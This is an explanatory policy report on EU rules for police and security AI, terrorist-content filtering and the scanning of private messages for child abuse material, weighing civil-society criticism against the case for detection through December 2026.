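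Public authorities must normally enter their high-risk systems in a public EU database, but police and migration authorities use a section that only officials can see. The coalition says this will make it impossible for journalists and the people affected to know where such systems operate. That is an overstatement, because Ferris and Lyall's partners uncovered many systems without a register, though this took researchers in four countries much of 2023 and 2024. Secrecy about an active investigation is easy to justify, but it is harder to justify keeping the public from knowing that a force owns a particular program.

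Some listed systems may escape the high-risk duties because their makers can declare that they pose no significant risk. Maggiore and colleagues report that the Parliament's own legal service worried about the "high level of subjectivity left to companies". Makers cannot do this for systems that profile individuals, so the exemption matters less for person-based policing tools than for others.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities.

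| Rules | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on individual crime prediction and live biometric identification | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk police and migration systems, including approval for searches of recordings | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Compliance of AI in large EU databases | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

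The Omnibus also clarifies what counts as an older system. If a maker lawfully sold one unit before the December 2027 deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A police force could therefore buy such a product in 2028 and have until August 2030 to comply.

The database deadline, which also appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), covers AI inside Eurodac, the Schengen Information System and ETIAS, the travel-authorisation system. The bans in Article 5 already apply to this AI, so Statewatch's *Automating Authority* slightly overstates the case when it describes a "total exemption" until 2030. The delay matters because eu-LISA, the agency that runs these databases, is building tools to profile and assess travellers, which could be used on millions of people before the other rules apply.

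### What governments asked for

Maggiore and colleagues analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors and spoke to participants. The documents show that France pressed for exceptions throughout, often with support from other governments.

On 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later backed the French position. A year later France and six other countries asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban.

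Spain, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland opposed a complete ban on predictive policing. Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings in late 2023, called it "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". France wanted police to be able to use visible signs of religion or politics, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. It also warned that strict rules could drive companies to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role".

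The argument about terrorism supports a narrow power to look for dangerous people. It is a weaker reason to leave police free to use emotion recognition, or to keep the public from knowing which systems police have. The argument about companies concerns Europe's industry and doesn't show that police need the tools.

European police chiefs also lobbied, publicly calling for exemptions in May 2022. Less publicly, according to Statewatch's report, an informal group of senior officers called the European Clearing Board worked to influence the Council's position. A document that Statewatch obtained credits the group's lobbying with "important changes" to that position, including on remote biometrics and the publication of police systems. Organisations have reason to exaggerate their own influence, but the changes listed in the document match exceptions that governments later defended.

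### The national-security exemption

Article 2(3) goes further than any of these exceptions. It exempts AI from the whole Act when a ministry, police force, private company or any other organisation supplies or uses it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The bans then don't apply, nor do the rules on approval and registration. Governments justify this by pointing to the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

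Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police could now freely direct AI surveillance at climate protests if they had national-security concerns. But the Act exempts only systems used exclusively for purposes such as national security. Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that if a force also uses the same cameras to look for thieves, the system has to comply with the Act.

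Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also argues that the exemption conflicts with EU case law. In a 2020 ruling on the retention of telecoms data, the Court of Justice held that the national-security exception covers only activities the state carries out itself. Where a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law still applies. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction and exempts every type of organisation. Vogiatzoglou first states that the exemption contravenes earlier rulings and later that it "arguably" does, and only the Court can settle the question.

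She also doubts that anyone can apply the exemption cleanly. The Court defines national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests from serious destabilisation, such as terrorism. It defines public security, which covers ordinary police work and stays within the Act, in very similar terms. The Court separates the two by how serious and specific a threat is, but a company selling software can't know what kind of threat the buyer will face. A company that supplies both police and national security agencies would need one version that complies with the Act and another that doesn't. Vogiatzoglou suspects that this won't be profitable, and that governments may use the exemption less than critics fear. She may be too hopeful about large suppliers. According to Ferris and Lyall, Palantir, for example, is known for its ties to secret services and also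 supplies police in three German states.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, put a similar clause in its 2024 convention on AI. Under Article 3(2), countries need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" (Council of Europe, 2024). "Related to" is broader than the AI Act's "exclusively", but the clause expressly requires such activities to respect international human-rights law and democratic institutions. Another clause excludes national defence from the convention altogether.

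Civil-society groups had opposed a blanket exemption in a joint statement, listed as EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an EDRi member, wrote the best-known criticism of the final text on EDRi's site, listed as EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024). The Center objects to the security clause, to vague duties that may be hard to enforce, and to the omission of health and the environment from the convention's general principles. Neither text carries Berthélémy's name.

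The convention is unlikely to fill the gap in the AI Act because, under the proposed Council decision reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU would implement the convention only through the AI Act and other existing EU law. Vogiatzoglou finds the clause especially hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU country, has no general exclusion for national security.

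That older convention is one reason Protect Not Surveil's phrase "codify impunity" is wrong as a description of the law. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer who is "very critical" of how states use algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the AI Act doesn't make a practice legal. National constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Vogiatzoglou adds that EU data-protection law also still applies, for example when a security service uses personal data that an internet provider first collected.

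Ekker expects the exemptions to have little practical effect, which is harder to accept. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and social issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that oversight mostly begins after a violation. She says the people affected often lack the means to complain or the confidence that anyone will listen. Constitutional and data-protection claims also often depend on people finding out that police used a system on them, whereas a ban would put the burden on the authority before it acts.

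National governments can set stricter rules themselves. Danes je nov dan has asked Slovenia to define what counts as national security when authorities use AI, to tighten approval for searches of recorded footage, and to list every public-sector AI system, including those of the police and security services, in a public register.

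## Why does she oppose scanning messages and filtering content automatically?

One of Berthélémy's earlier subjects at EDRi was the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, which the Commission proposed in September 2018. The draft gave websites and platforms one hour to obey an order to remove terrorist material. It also called for "proactive measures", including automated tools to find new material and stop old material from reappearing. When national governments backed the plan that December, Diego Naranjo, speaking for EDRi, called these measures "an inevitable step towards pre-emptive censorship", EUbusiness reported. He also complained that governments had taken only eight weeks to agree.

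### Why context matters

EDRi and its allies objected that filters ignore context. Software can recognise footage of an execution, but it can't reliably tell whether an armed group posted it as propaganda or a human-rights group saved it as evidence. EPICENTER's *A Threat to Freedom* gives the example of the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war in Syria. YouTube's software removed the archive's videos faster than the archive's staff could back them up. A successful appeal can restore a video, but often too late for it to draw attention to the events it shows.

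The Christchurch attack of March 2019 showed why governments wanted automation. A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million videos of the attack within the first day (Pirang 2019, *New EU Regulation*). People could not have reviewed that many uploads in time. But finding copies of a known video is much easier than judging an unfamiliar one, so the attack is a better argument for software that matches known videos than for software that decides by itself what counts as terrorism.

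The Parliament excluded automatic filters from its version in April 2019, according to Greens/EFA's *Parliament improves the text to protect our freedoms* (2019). The final 2021 law kept the one-hour deadline and lets an authority in one EU country send an order to a company in another. A company that has never had an order from that authority normally gets 12 hours' notice of the procedure. The law exempts material shared for journalism, education, art or research.

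Companies with repeated problems must take "specific measures" against terrorist content, but authorities cannot require them to use automated tools. A coalition that included EDRi and Access Now warned that these measures could still include upload filters. The coalition is right that large platforms may choose filters, since they have few other ways to check so many posts.

EDRi also criticised Europol's role in supplying data for platforms' filters. Europol flags suspected terrorist material to companies, which decide whether to remove it under their own terms of service. Since the 2022 reform, it can also exchange data with them when such material spreads rapidly in a crisis. If Europol wrongly lists a video, every platform that relies on the list may block it, including copies that journalists post, even if no court has ruled the video illegal.

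Evidence on how the law has worked supports part of the criticism. In a 2025 report based on research and interviews with experts, FRA, the EU's fundamental-rights agency, found a risk that companies remove too much content. It also found that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. These findings cover what both authorities and platforms do, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from the law or from automated tools.

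EDRi and five other groups challenged the French decree that implements the law. France's highest administrative court rejected their case in June 2025 and refused to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice, according to EDRi's *French Administrative Supreme Court illegitimately buries the debate over internet censorship law* (2025).

### From public posts to private messages

The CSA Regulation, which the Commission proposed in May 2022, would extend automated detection to private messages. Under the original draft, a court or independent authority could issue a "detection order" requiring a service to search for child sexual abuse. An order could cover known images, new images and grooming, where an adult approaches a child online to abuse them.

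To find known abuse images, a company turns each picture into a fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have verified as abuse, so the software doesn't have to interpret the picture. Context also matters less than it does with terrorist videos, because there is almost never a lawful reason to send such an image to a friend.

New images have no hash on the list, so a classifier, software trained on examples, has to estimate whether they show abuse. It may mistake a family's beach photo for a crime. Software that looks for grooming has to infer intentions from a conversation. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which sets the current rules for voluntary scanning, requires a person to confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports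 it. It sets no such condition for a match with a known image.

End-to-end encryption makes all three searches harder. The sender's phone scrambles a message, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company can't read the message, so it can't check a photo on its servers. Client-side scanning moves the check to the phone. Before the app encrypts a photo, it compares the photo's hash with a list or runs a classifier on it. The app can alert the company or an authority if it finds a match, and otherwise encrypts and sends the photo as usual.

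The encryption still works, but it no longer guarantees that only the sender and recipient learn what a message contains. In a 2021 paper, cryptography and security researchers argued that the method amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images, replies that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. Its reply is convincing for innocent photos, since matching reveals almost nothing about them, but it doesn't settle who controls the list of images. Users can't tell from a hash what their phone is scanning for, and a later government could add other material.

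### What Berthélémy argues about encryption

In work published under her name, Berthélémy objects on the grounds of security for everyone who uses encrypted apps. Tomova and Berthélémy (2023), in *Are we about to lose the last pillar of our digital security?*, wrote that the draft law threatened to install "de facto spyware on each device". They saw it as part of a wider trend of police hacking whole communication networks, which connects this argument to her criticism of the EncroChat operation. They also argued that breaking encryption would not solve deep social problems, and that the loss of privacy would be most serious for marginalised people.

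"Spyware" is too strong a word if it implies that someone can read everything on the phone, since a scanner for known images reports only matches. The word is fairer as a description of who is in control, because the phone's owner could not refuse the scan or inspect the list of images it looks for.

EDRi's archive of her articles also contains a network statement from February 2024 against encryption backdoors, and an article from the following month about spyware attacks on members of the Parliament's defence committee, who depend on secure phones too. A joint letter published by CDT (2025), an American digital-rights group, similarly says that companies are expected under the EU's own cybersecurity rules to protect their systems with measures such as encryption, while the Commission keeps looking for ways to bypass it.

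Naranjo, Jakubowska and de Brouwer led EDRi's work on the CSA Regulation itself. Under them, the network held that authorities should not undermine encryption or scan the messages of people they don't suspect. Berthélémy's articles are consistent with that position.

### How false alarms add up

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms if almost everything it checks is lawful. Suppose a service carries a billion messages, of which one in a million, or 1,000 in total, is illegal. Software that detects 90% of the illegal messages flags 900 correctly. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful messages, it produces about a million false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

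These are not measured rates, and matching known images can err far less often. If the software wrongly flagged one lawful message in ten million, the same service would have about 100 false alarms, and nine out of ten flags would be right.

Targeting suspects can help as much as improving the software. Suppose the original software, which wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful messages, checks only a million messages from suspects, and one in 100 is illegal. It finds 9,000 of the 10,000 illegal messages and wrongly flags 990 lawful ones, so again about nine in ten flagged messages are illegal.

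Human checks can stop most mistakes from reaching the police, but in the first example the checkers would have to look at a million lawful private messages. The 2026 rules require companies to publish the number and rate of their false alarms. The first reports, due in early 2027, should be a better basis for judging the risk than invented figures.

### The case for detection

Supporters of scanning argue that police depend on it. The centre-right EPP Group, the Parliament's largest, said in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that up to 99% of reports of child abuse material have come from platforms' voluntary searches. It said as many as 55,000 reports a day went missing when the legal basis for these searches lapsed in 2026. Kerry Smith, who heads the IWF, called the decision that caused the lapse "a devastating failure", according to Daily Sabah's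 *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules*.

The figures show that the present system relies heavily on scanning, but they don't measure how many children scanning protects, because a report is not a confirmed crime and some reports are mistakes. Even when scanning finds no new offender, it can still help a victim whose images have circulated for years, because removing the images stops more people from seeing them.

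Child-rights groups also want companies to look for grooming and new images. Matching can only find images that someone has already identified, so it can miss a child who is being abused now. This is the best argument for classifiers, but mistakes are also most likely when looking for grooming and new images.

In confidential talks in November, Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That supports searching platforms more thoroughly, but it is a weak reason to scan private messages, because the organisations evidently found the videos without scanning any. The Commission's representative argued that legal uncertainty had kept some companies from searching on a large scale.

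The argument for police access goes beyond child abuse. Commissioner Virkkunen said in 2025 that police were "losing ground to criminals" because investigators lacked access to data, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The end of encryption as we know it?*. That explains why governments want a way around encryption, but it also adds to the fear that they would later use a scanner built for abuse images to look for other crimes.

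Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, says that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. He wants searches limited to known material and identified suspects, and ordered by a judge. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, expects the courts to strike down anything broader. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists also urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaign page by a former member of the Parliament.

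### The votes of 2026

EU privacy law normally forbids companies from searching private messages. Since 2021, a temporary exception had let them voluntarily search messages for child sexual abuse, and it was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed extending it by two years.

| Date | Question before the Parliament | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Extend to August 2027, with narrower scanning | 458 | 103 | 63 |
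| 26 March | Extend the exception, after talks with governments failed | 228 | 311 | 92 |
| 9 July | Reject the governments' text reviving it | 314 | 276 | 17 |
| 9 July | Reject that text as amended | 276 | 286 | 30 |

In its March position, the European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known or flagged material and to people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. Governments did not agree, and the exception lapsed.

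They then sent a new text back for a second reading. In July, 38 more members voted to reject it than to keep it. The revived exception survived because rejection at that stage needed an absolute majority of 360, as the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) explains.

The Parliament managed to exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning checks a message before the app encrypts it. Governments accepted the change on 23 July, and the exception now runs until 3 April 2028. France objected in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) that the wording on encryption was "very broad", but said it had agreed so that reports could resume.

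### The talks in December 2026

The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Parliament and eventually national governments resisted the Commission's plan to scan encrypted messages, and by June 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded those messages.

Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the remaining dispute as a choice between letting companies voluntarily scan all users and making them scan suspects. Governments favour voluntary scanning, and at least nine of them want it to cover known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament prefers compulsory searches for known material, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. This is close to Berthélémy's demand on Europol, that police should show a link to a crime before they share someone's data.

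Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that governments fear searching only individual users would find less abuse than companies find now. One compromise would allow searches of "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. If a part of a service can mean all its private chats, this would permit most of what the Parliament wants to prevent.

Encryption became an issue again just before the final round. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the governments' meetings, proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo already scan voluntarily, but only messages without end-to-end encryption.

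National ambassadors discussed the proposals on 2 December, and negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, will stay in force until April 2028.
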